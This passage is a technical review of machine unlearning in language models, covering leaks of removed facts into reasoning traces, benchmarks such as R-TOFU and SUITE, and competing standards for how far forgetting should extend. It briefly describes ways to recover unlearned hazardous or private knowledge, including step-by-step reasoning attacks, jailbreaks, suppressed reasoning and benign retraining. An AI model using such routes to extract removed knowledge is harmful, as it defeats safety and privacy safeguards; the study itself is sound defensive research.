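With r = 0.9 and u = 0.1, unlearning that lowers s from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers accuracy from 0.82 to 0.26. Written reasoning helps the unlearned model if it would score 0.15 without writing anything, and hurts it if it would score 0.40. When Shah and colleagues prompted unlearned models to work step by step, average accuracy on two-hop questions hardly changed. Writing may have made no difference, or it may have helped on some questions and hurt on others, and only results for individual questions would show which.

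In most experiments on written reasoning, researchers ask the model directly for the removed fact and check whether it appears in the reasoning, the answer or both. A fact that appears only in the reasoning is still a leak, but the model is stating the fact in a place that older tests didn't cover, rather than using it indirectly.

### Leaks in the reasoning and in the answer

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before each answer. Unlearning has to remove a fact from both the trace and the answer without damaging the model's ability to reason.

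Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a benchmark that measures both requirements in models that handle images as well as text. The questions concern profiles of people, some of which the model should forget. Reasoning information leakage (RIL) measures how much of a forgotten profile turns up in the traces. A program looks for the exact words, such as "Japan" for someone who lives there, and a language model judges whether the trace implies the fact, for instance by mentioning Tokyo. The score is

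RIL = ½ × (share of traces with the exact words) + ½ × (share of traces that imply the fact).

Reasoning capability retention (RCR) measures reasoning about material that the model should keep. It is the share of the model's reasoning traces that a language model judge accepts as valid and supported by the evidence in at least two of three votes.

The table gives results, in percent, for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to forget 5 percent of the profiles. R²MU is a version of RMU for reasoning models. R-MUSE, the method Li, Yao and colleagues propose, leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's activations towards those associated with a refusal.

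| | Correct classification answers | RIL |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| NPO | 55.6 | 74.3 |
| R²MU | 57.0 | 66.2 |
| R-MUSE | 32.5 | 48.2 |
| R-MUSE, built from answers only | 46.0 | 76.0 |
| R-MUSE, built from reasoning only | 50.0 | 62.0 |

NPO and R²MU hardly reduced correct answers, so the leaks in their traces are unsurprising. In the two partial versions of R-MUSE, suppressing the answer did little to reduce leakage in the trace, but suppressing the trace also reduced correct answers. The version built from answers lowered correct answers by 14.7 points and leakage by only 6.4, while the version built from reasoning lowered leakage by 20.4 points and correct answers by 10.7.

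RIL understates how many traces leak. A trace that contains the exact words can count in both halves of the score, and some traces must have counted twice, because scores could not otherwise exceed 50 percent. The share of traces with either kind of leak lies between RIL and twice RIL, which is 48.2 to 96.4 percent after R-MUSE.

A clearer comparison of the two parts comes from text models. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini sorted the traces. A trace counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. The figures are percentages:

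| | Correct answers | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, before unlearning | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama after RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama after R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, before unlearning | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen after RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen after R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 |

Guessing gets 25 percent of these questions right, so the answers after RMU suggest that little knowledge was left. On Llama, the margin above guessing shrank to 16 percent of its original size, but 27 percent of the original leaks in the traces remained. On Qwen, the figures were 11 percent and 36 percent. The comparison is rough, because a trace can add relevant background without containing enough to answer the question. Still, checking only the answers would have underestimated how much these models leaked in their traces.

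Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, separated the two parts more deliberately. They added reasoning to TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors. DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned about similar questions on real authors, and GPT-4o then wrote traces in the same style for the invented ones. After training the eight-billion-parameter distilled Llama on the result, they directed unlearning at the answers, at the traces or at both. Their forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores for removing 1 percent of the authors:

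| What the unlearning trained | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the answer | 0.370 | 0.184 |
| Gradient ascent on the trace | 0.569 | 0.461 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.380 | 0.430 |
| "I don't know" as the answer only | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| "I don't know" in place of trace and answer | 0.343 | 0.407 |
| A trace that reasons its way to "I don't know" | 0.675 | 0.535 |

Training the model to say "I don't know" only in the answer removed almost all of the targeted facts from the answer but left nearly all of them in the trace. Gradient ascent on the trace suppressed the answer better than gradient ascent on the answer. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training on the trace blocks the intermediate steps from which the model would reconstruct the answer. If so, the answers depended on the written reasoning. But the pattern didn't hold for larger removals. With 10 percent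 of the authors in the forget set, training on the answer worked better, with an answer score of 0.584 compared with 0.329 for training on the trace.

These scores mix word overlap with other measures of similarity, so they aren't leak rates. Before the model had learned anything about the invented authors, its answers already scored 0.404 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.742 afterwards. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) similarly reports that a reference model never trained on TOFU's forget set still gave facts from that set, including some that would be hard to guess, in a considerable portion of its responses.

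Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, scored several of these methods again on the same Llama model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging whether each answer contained the removed fact. With 10 percent of the authors removed, 81 percent of answers leaked after gradient ascent on the trace, and 83.5 percent leaked after training on traces that end in "I don't know". The traces averaged 0.70 and 0.80 respectively, on a scale where 1 means the fact is clearly present. By this measure, neither method hid the facts in the answers or the traces. Unlearning in a reasoning model therefore doesn't always remove a fact from the answer while leaving it in the trace, although training on answers alone commonly has that result.

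### When incoherent reasoning passes for forgetting

R²MU pushes the activations on reasoning traces about hazardous material towards random values, as RMU does with ordinary text. A further term keeps the activations on mathematical reasoning at their original values. Without that term, the Llama model's average on three tests of difficult mathematics and science fell from 52.7 to 0 percent. The average was 52.6 percent when the term was included and 49.5 percent after plain RMU.

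The low leak rates of R²MU may come from incoherent output rather than successful removal. Wang, Fan and colleagues count a trace as clean if its content is irrelevant to the question, so gibberish counts as clean. When Maccoby and Wang applied R²MU to R-TOFU, the model produced incoherent output on 95 to 100 percent of questions about forgotten authors. In their example, it repeated fragments and line breaks and never finished its reasoning. They used the settings that had worked best in the original experiments, which may have been too strong for this material. But Li, Yao and colleagues also found that R²MU badly damaged the reasoning of their multimodal models, which often repeated words such as "wait".

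R-TOFU's score for traces rewards this kind of failure. It lowers the forgetting score for any resemblance to the original trace, even a harmless opening that restates the question. A row of a thousand full stops scores well because it looks nothing like the original. Maccoby and Wang therefore dropped the similarity measures and kept only the language model's judgement of whether the trace contains the fact.

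### Turning the reasoning off

Yoon and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of unlearned models by forcing the thinking section to be empty or filling it with a short remark that the question needs little thought. Most of the models revealed more of the forgotten answers this way than with normal reasoning, although suppression should reduce leaks if written reasoning helps a model recover removed facts. After four rounds of training to say "I don't know" in both trace and answer, one model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones when its reasoning was suppressed.

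This is probably because the training made the refusal depend on the reasoning. The model learned to write that it doesn't know and then to answer accordingly, so skipping the reasoning removes the trigger for the refusal. RMU doesn't train refusals, and Wang, Fan and colleagues' models stayed within about 0.1 points of their previous accuracy on WMDP when given an empty thinking section.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, found both effects in a single experiment. They taught a distilled Qwen model about 60 invented authors and trained it to restate an author's biography in its trace before giving it as the answer. They then applied NPO to the answers only. Afterward, they supplied the first six tokens of a distinctive phrase from each biography and checked for the complete phrase. It appeared in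 83 percent of the traces but only 60 percent of the answers, down from 100 percent before unlearning.

Next they replaced the model's own trace with a short neutral sentence. The share of answers with the complete phrase fell to 37 percent, and with an empty trace it fell to 20 percent. When they repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, the same replacements raised the share to between 98 and 100 percent, so the trace had helped the first model produce the phrase but hindered the second.

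Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a gap between trace and answer doesn't by itself show that the weights hold a hidden memory. They are right that the size of the gap is a poor measure of what the model stores, since the unlearning never trained the trace and changing the prompt changes the answers so much. But if the model can complete the phrase from six tokens, the weights must hold it in some form, because the phrase was invented and the rest of it wasn't in the prompt.

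They also show that the measurement can easily fail. A distilled Llama model left out the marker that ends the reasoning in at least 60 percent of its replies, so the scoring program counted those replies as answers with no trace. It reported leaks in 8 percent of traces and 100 percent of answers. NPO hadn't removed the phrase from the answers at all, and the low figure for traces was a scoring error.

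*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses step-by-step reasoning to extract knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have erased, according to Li, Fan and Zhuang.

### Catching or replacing a leak

REDaCT, the method of Maccoby and Wang, watches the reasoning and intervenes when a removed fact appears:

1. The model writes its trace and answer as usual.
2. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace for forgotten information.
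3. If it finds any, the system cuts the trace just before the first leaking sentence.
4. The system inserts a sequence of learned vectors in its place, which steer the model towards a refusal, and the model continues from there.
5. The system checks the new trace and answer, and repeats the process if necessary.

On R-TOFU, the model leaked no answers and refused coherently every time. Its general performance stayed within 0.016 of the original 0.787. However, the inserted vectors were trained on data from the same direct questions used in this test, so the perfect score partly reflects familiar material.

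Maccoby and Wang also tested new questions that each drew on about three related facts from the forget set. The original model leaked on all of them. With REDaCT, no answers leaked, and the traces scored between 0.92 and 0.99 for forgetting. These questions, which they call indirect, were built to bring out the forgotten facts themselves. A multi-hop question that used a forgotten fact only as a premise would be a harder test, because the model might use the fact without stating it in a sentence the classifier could catch. Like MUNCH, REDaCT leaves the fact in the weights and filters what the user sees.

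Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, prefer to replace the reasoning. The original model generates a false answer to a question about the forget set, then writes a plausible chain of thought that leads to it. They then train the model to prefer this version to its current output. Each round uses fresh output, so new leaks become examples to avoid. They argue that a refusal can show an attacker which facts the developer removed, while a false answer looks like any other. They report that the method removes the target knowledge from both traces and answers. *GUARD* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier methods for disrupting traces without replacing them with a natural alternative.

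Indirect use of an unlearned fact is also easier to test when the model gives a false answer in place of the fact. As with an edited fact, the model can be asked a question that depends on it. If a model now names someone else as Tesla's chief executive but still answers "Pretoria" when asked where the chief executive was born, that would suggest it still uses the original fact or a shortcut.

### Removing the knowledge behind one step

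Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, use unlearning to test whether a chain of thought reflects the knowledge that a model relies on. They unlearn the knowledge in one step of the model's written solution and see whether its answer to the problem changes.

In a made-up example, the question is whether a candle could burn on the surface of the Moon. The model writes that a flame needs oxygen, that the Moon has almost no atmosphere, and that the candle would therefore go out. The experimenters apply NPO to the sentence about oxygen and ask the question again. They then return to the original model and do the same with the next sentence.

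The model answers without written reasoning both before and after the unlearning. Earlier studies deleted or altered a sentence in the written reasoning, but a model can still retrieve the missing information from its weights. Here the experimenters change the weights instead, and the model has no written reasoning to use.

They report two measures. One counts a chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any single step changes the model's answer. The other gives each step a value for its influence,

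p(original answer, before unlearning) − p(original answer, after unlearning),

so it can register a step that weakens the answer without overturning it.

The experiments covered four models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with roughly three to eight billion parameters each. Each model answered up to 250 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the fourth set tests whether models can judge if statements about sport are plausible.

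Unlearning a single reasoning step often changed the answer, and the new reasoning the models then wrote also supported different answers. Unlearning did little damage elsewhere. In the larger Llama model, it lowered the probability of the targeted sentence by 21 to 48 percent, depending on the question set, but 95.7 to 98.3 percent of answers to unrelated questions from the same sets stayed the same. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

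This is evidence that models use the knowledge in a reasoning step even when they don't write the step down. It also shows that unlearning can change an answer that depends on the removed knowledge, whereas in the experiments of Choi and colleagues such answers mostly stayed the same. One difference is that Tutek and colleagues unlearn a sentence that the model wrote for the same question they ask again. Some of these sentences state the conclusion, so unlearning "the candle would go out" could change the answer even if the model had never used the fact about oxygen.

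Some changes will also be accidents. If 97 percent of unrelated answers survive each round of unlearning, and a chain of thought has five steps, at least one of the five rounds would change the answer by accident in about

1 − 0.97⁵ = 14 percent

of cases, assuming that the accidents are independent. The first measure would call all of these chains faithful. Unlearning five unrelated sentences of similar length and asking the same question would give a better baseline.

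An unchanged answer is hard to interpret too, because the unlearning may have been incomplete or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound. They also asked people to judge the steps, and the steps that most influenced the model were not the ones people found plausible as explanations. This makes reading a chain of thought an unreliable way to tell which facts, if removed, would affect a model's answers.

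### Whole tasks after unlearning

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to help complete a task, which WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test.

There is a good argument that low scores should predict failure on long tasks, which may need many facts at once. If unlearning leaves a model with a random half of the relevant facts and a task needs ten of them, the chance that the model has all ten is about one in a thousand.

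But a model working on a task, unlike one answering a test question, can write out its reasoning, learn from failed attempts, look things up, and deduce missing facts from ones it retained. The experiments with RMU on WMDP give some reason to worry about this. The models' accuracy was close to chance, yet 20 to 31 percent of their reasoning traces contained relevant knowledge that they could have built on.

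Wang, Fan and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to real use. They unlearned with STAR-1, a set of safety-related prompts and reasoning, and measured how often the models then responded safely to harmful requests. The Llama model's average rate of safe responses across three collections of requests rose from 51.7 percent before unlearning to 63.6 percent with RMU and 84.0 percent with R²MU. These scores don't measure what a model can do, because a refusal, an incoherent reply and a useless attempt to comply can all count as safe.

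Unlearning can also damage a model's general reasoning. When RMU was used to remove hazardous knowledge from the Qwen model, the model's accuracy on a set of unrelated competition mathematics problems fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. A model damaged this way might fail a hazardous task because it can no longer reason through a long problem. If someone later restored its reasoning with ordinary training, the knowledge could become usable again.

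An experimenter could study the question with harmless material by teaching a model an invented software library of 200 functions and then making it unlearn 20 of them. The model would answer multiple-choice questions about those 20 functions and repair programs that use them, without seeing the library's documentation. Running the repaired programs would give an objective score. A reference copy that never learned the 20 functions would show how many repairs need no knowledge of them, and programs that use only the other 180 would reveal general damage. If the unlearned model did no better than guessing on the questions but repaired more programs than the reference copy, the multiple-choice test would have missed knowledge the model could still use. Repeating the experiment with several unlearning methods would show how well multiple-choice scores predict repair scores.

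*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a whole-task test for a different purpose, to find out whether language models can make scientific discoveries or only recombine what they have memorized. The experimenter would remove a known result from a model, along with its paraphrases, the lemmas that support it and the statements that follow from it in several steps. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. This is a position paper with no experiments.

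In Yang's test, the experimenter hopes the model will reconstruct the unlearned fact, whereas a developer who has promised to delete the fact would consider this a leak. The experimenter must first rule out residual knowledge, because a model that still stores the Pythagorean theorem could write a proof that looks like a discovery. The experimenter must also avoid deep unlearning, which removes everything from which the model could deduce the theorem. Since the axioms of geometry imply the theorem, deep unlearning would make the task impossible.

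The difficulty of the derivation would depend largely on how many of the lemmas the experimenter removes. If the derivation fails, the experimenter would also need to check that the model can still prove another theorem of similar difficulty from the same axioms. If it can't, the unlearning may have damaged its ability to do geometry.

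## How far the forgetting of one fact should reach

A model that has unlearned only the fact that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive may still answer "Pretoria" when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal, and researchers use at least three standards.

### Three standards for one removed fact

The first standard is that an unlearned model should match a model retrained without the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how later training on harmless data can bring removed content back, defines success this way. The argument for it is that the developer promised to remove the influence of certain data, and a retrained model has none of that influence. If the retrained model could still work out who runs Tesla, the deleted data played no part in its answer. A model that meets this standard also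 keeps everything it would have learned without that data.

But retraining excludes texts rather than individual facts. If the developer deletes every article that mentions Musk's position, the reference model may never learn his birthplace, because most biographies give both. If the developer deletes only the sentences that state the position, the reference model still learns his birthplace, but it also learns from many remaining clues about who runs the company. The reference model's answers therefore depend on which texts the developer chooses to delete.

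The second standard is that nobody should be able to get the content out of the model by any route. Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care whether protected content is fully inaccessible, not whether the model fails to answer one phrasing of a question. A person harmed by the release of a fact is harmed just as much if the model deduced it. Wei and colleagues conclude that unlearning must also break up the knowledge that supports the fact, as do Wang and colleagues, who introduced DUMIC. *UIPE* (2025) proposes removing knowledge that is highly correlated with the target, and reports that this improved gradient ascent and its variants on TOFU and WMDP.

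Papers often combine these two standards, although they conflict when the retained data imply the removed fact. Shah and colleagues define removal as matching a model trained without the forget set, but also expect the unlearned model to fail the question about *The Shining*. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* likewise expects a model that matches the retrained one to give uninformative or irrelevant answers about the forget set.

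The third standard is to forget narrowly. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) want a model to keep every fact that isn't part of the target. Most of those facts concern other people or serve other purposes, and nobody asked for their removal. They also warn that companies could use unlearning to hide information that is merely inconvenient to them. Such a company could hide more if each removal reached further.

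The table applies the three standards to the Tesla example.

| Should the model still answer? | Match the retrained model | Inaccessible by any route | Forget narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Tesla's chief executive? | Only if the retained data imply it | No | No |
| Where was Tesla's chief executive born? | Only if the retained data lead to it | No | Not by using the removed fact |
| Where was Musk born? | Yes, unless the deleted texts were the only source | Yes | Yes |
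| Who presents Tesla's results to investors? | Yes, with the same exception | Probably not | Yes |

The standards largely agree that the model should still answer correctly when asked where Musk was born, since his birthplace alone reveals nothing about his job. They disagree about whether it should answer "Pretoria" when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. The second standard counts that answer as a leak, because a user could compare it with the birthplaces of likely candidates and identify Musk.

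By the narrow standard, whether the model has forgotten the fact depends on how it reached the answer. If it used the removed fact, it hasn't forgotten that fact, but if it had learned a direct association between Tesla and Pretoria, it is allowed to keep that association as separate knowledge. The output is the same in both cases, so a tester needs a reference model or some other control to apply the standard.

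Broad and narrow forgetting conflict in the question about Tesla's results. Peleg and colleagues want the model to be unable to infer a forgotten fact from the facts it retains, but they also want it to keep every other fact. No model can do both when the retained facts imply the forgotten one, as they do in the family test of Wu and colleagues.

### What the purpose changes

For a copyright claim, a model retrained without the disputed work is a sensible standard. Copyright generally protects how a work expresses something, not the facts it reports. A newspaper that objects to a model reproducing its article about Musk has no claim on the fact that he runs Tesla, which the model could have learned elsewhere. The model could therefore still acceptably answer "Pretoria" if asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. Novels are harder because much of a model's information about Harry Potter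 comes from fans and reviewers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't reliably separate the books from fan pages without outside sources or manual work.

Privacy is a better reason for the second standard. If a patient asks a developer to remove a diagnosis, stopping the model from stating it helps little if the model still lists the patient's prescriptions. Privacy depends on how much a user can learn from the model's answers. Suppose a user knows that one of four people holds a certain job, and the model says the holder was born in Pretoria. That identifies the holder if only one of the four was born there, but it doesn't narrow the choice if all four were. A privacy test could therefore allow some indirect answers, even ones that the model reached through the removed fact.

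With hazardous knowledge, such answers can be dangerous even if they reveal nothing about the removed fact. Matching a retrained model does little to ensure safety if the retrained model could work out, say, a removed reaction temperature from ordinary chemistry. But removing the ordinary chemistry would make the model useless to students and researchers, so the developer has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up for a given reduction in risk.

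The legal argument for the second standard is less settled than the practical one. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies only on certain grounds, and the article doesn't mention language models or facts that a model could infer. Shah and colleagues say that such laws may require developers to remove data from models, but they state what regulators want only as a belief and cite no regulator. If a model that can deduce a diagnosis counts as holding that personal data, a developer would need something close to the second standard. If only the influence of the person's training data counts, matching a retrained model might be enough.

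### Whether a model can match its reference

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent and NPO, can't reliably meet the first standard. Developers usually train a model in stages, and two models that have seen the same data in different orders end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues ask whether one method can bring both models to the same retrained reference.

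They prove a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. After t steps of gradient ascent, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where X holds the k forget-set inputs, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Both models move away from the same correct answers, so those answers cancel out when one update is subtracted from the other. What remains is the old difference, which grows with each step in the directions that the forget set covers. If M multiplies the difference in one direction by 0.1, for example, that part grows by 10 percent per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. At some point, the two models are too far apart for both to be close to one reference.

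A defender of the standard could reply that the reference model should be retrained in the same order as the original, which would give each of the two models its own target. The distance between these fixed targets wouldn't grow, so the models would still end up too far apart if unlearning went on long enough. But that is expected, because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and eventually overshoots any target, so the practical question is what happens in the first few steps.

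Yu and colleagues tested whether training order affects unlearning in Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, which covered following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, and then made the model unlearn them. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. On some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the order.

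These experiments show that training order matters early on. Yu and colleagues only compared the unlearned models with each other, so the experiments don't show how far any model was from its reference.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter Llama two wordings of an unsafe answer to each of 40 prompts, and also a refusal. They trained it in six different orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal, which they call deep forgetting. Their terms concern paraphrases, whereas Wu and colleagues use "deep" for blocking a deduction from other facts. Still, if training history determines whether forgetting extends even to a paraphrase, a developer can't assume that a method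 that worked on one model will reach indirect questions on another.

The result limits what a developer can promise, but it doesn't make the retrained model the wrong standard. The result also doesn't cover methods that train on a retain set, including most of those that left a working model in the multi-hop experiments. Yu and colleagues expect such methods to become resource-intensive, because the retained data they need tends to grow with the variety of what the model has to keep.

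### Forgetting a disaster but keeping the shuttle

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark for narrow forgetting called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events). It has four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each consists of 25 facts, and the test has three questions about each fact:

- **Direct** questions name the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
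- **Reversed** questions give the fact and ask for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- **Indirect** questions describe the topic without naming it, for example as the disaster of January 1986, and ask for the same fact.

Unlearning methods can train on the direct and reversed questions but not the indirect ones. Each question comes in 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of them.

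The retained questions fall into 16 tiers by how close they are to the topic. The closest tier for *Challenger* covers the shuttle itself, including the year of its first flight, and more distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Five tiers appear only in the test. Other questions are used to check whether a model has become worse at anything that merely resembles the topic, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres or the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific.

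The removed fact is the answer to each of SUITE's indirect questions, as in the question about Jack Torrance. SUITE doesn't include questions where the removed fact is only a step toward the answer, as in the one that leads to Pretoria. A question of that second kind would be whether the disaster of January 1986 happened within two minutes of liftoff. A model could pass SUITE and still use the figure of 73 seconds to answer that question.

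The design does provide a paired count, which the earlier multi-hop experiments lacked. Peleg and colleagues report the share of facts that direct questions reveal, and the share that direct or indirect questions reveal. The difference is the share that only indirect questions reveal. When they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on direct questions about *Challenger* alone, RMU left 4 percent of the facts open to direct questions but 80 percent open to the two kinds together. The model could therefore give 19 of the 25 facts only when the question left out the shuttle's name. The count was three facts each for NPO, PDU and gradient ascent with retain-set training, and zero for the other two methods. (PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints.)

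RMU apparently leaked because it had attached its disruption to the capitalized name "Challenger", which indirect questions don't contain. The model produced gibberish for all ten unrelated questions that contained "Challenger", but gave plausible answers when the word was in lower case. The leak is good evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model was chaining facts together.

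### What a score of zero cost

In the main experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics one after another, starting with *Challenger*. The tables show Llama's results, in percent, after all four removals. JensUn trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set while keeping its outputs on retained questions close to the original. Peleg and colleagues propose JensUn++ as an improved version.

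| *Challenger* disaster | Known from direct or indirect questions | Known from reversed questions | Gibberish answers | Retained questions correct | Questions about the shuttle correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0 | 0 | 98.2 | 43.1 | 8 |
| NPO | 20 | 0 | 23.0 | 41.5 | 28 |
| PDU | 24 | 0 | 85.2 | 45.8 | 24 |
| JensUn | 12 | 16 | 83.8 | 46.9 | 16 |
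| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 32 |

| Salem witch trials | Known from direct or indirect questions | Known from reversed questions | Gibberish answers | Retained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80 | 96 | 0.6 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 8 | 72 | 82.5 | 53.1 |
| NPO | 12 | 80 | 27.8 | 42.7 |
| PDU | 28 | 60 | 79.3 | 56.3 |
| JensUn | 16 | 16 | 60.5 | 52.8 |
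| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

Two methods, gradient ascent and JensUn++, reached zero on *Challenger*. After gradient ascent, nearly every answer about the disaster was gibberish, and the model could answer only 2 of 25 questions about the shuttle, down from 11. Its MMLU score hardly changed (57.2, down from 58.0), so the damage would not have shown up on a general knowledge test. With JensUn++, the model refused questions about the disaster in clear sentences and still answered 8 of the 25 shuttle questions. That is a much better result, though the model lost over a quarter of what it had known about the shuttle.

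The Salem results are a fairer comparison, because Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on *Challenger*. Reversed questions again recovered none of the facts after JensUn++, but they recovered 72 percent after gradient ascent. That figure probably overstates what the model retained. Reversed questions about Salem all point to the same topic, so a model that links accusations of witchcraft with Salem can answer many of them without retaining the details.

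JensUn++ may only suppress the facts. A model trained to refuse right after the question could still reveal 40 percent of the *Challenger* facts through direct or indirect questions, even though its training loss was almost zero. To prevent this, JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse partway through a correct answer. This reduced the figure to zero when *Challenger* was the only topic. In the main experiment, foreign-language questions, role play and other jailbreaks revealed at most two percent more of the facts with any unlearning method.

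The stronger evidence of suppression comes from further training. Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to remove all four topics at once from Ministral, another three-billion-parameter model, and the share of known facts fell to zero. They then trained the model on the retained questions, which didn't contain the removed facts, and the share rose to 23 percent. Some answers may have been lucky guesses by a model that had stopped refusing, but most of the facts were probably still in the weights. The same training raised the share only from 8 to 11 percent on Llama and from 10 to 12 percent on the larger Qwen3.5-9B. JensUn++ therefore does well by the narrow standard, but someone with the weights may still be able to recover part of what it removed.

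### Drawing the boundary

Unlearning methods don't confine forgetting to the intended topic by themselves. When the retain set covered other space missions but not the shuttle, all six methods that Peleg and colleagues tried reduced the share of shuttle questions the model answered correctly, from 44 percent to between 0 and 16 percent. After unlearning with JensUn++, for example, the model refused to give the year of *Challenger*'s first flight. When the retain set included questions about the shuttle, the model unlearned with JensUn++ still answered 36 percent of them correctly.

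Better training data also improved forgetting. With NPO, training on direct questions alone left 96 percent of the *Challenger* facts recoverable through at least one kind of question, while training on SUITE's full set left 12 percent. Some of the improvement comes from training on reversed questions, which were also in the test.

Peleg and colleagues criticize the test of Shah and colleagues because it used a model to separate the facts to forget from the facts to keep. The model may have put some facts in the wrong group, so part of the damage to nearby facts in that test could be correct forgetting.

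Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, call unlearning superficial if it fails to erase interconnected knowledge that it should remove, or if it erases irrelevant knowledge. FaithUn tests for the second error with questions about unrelated facts that have the same answer as the forgotten fact. For example, a method that simply blocked Musk's name would stop the model from saying who runs Tesla, but also from saying who founded SpaceX.

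Someone has to decide which connected facts the model should lose before the definition can be applied. In the Tesla example, the developer could put Musk's birthplace and his role at SpaceX in the retain set, and add the question about the chief executive's birthplace to the forget set. The fact that Musk presents Tesla's results could go in either set, depending on why the developer wants the model to forget that he is chief executive.
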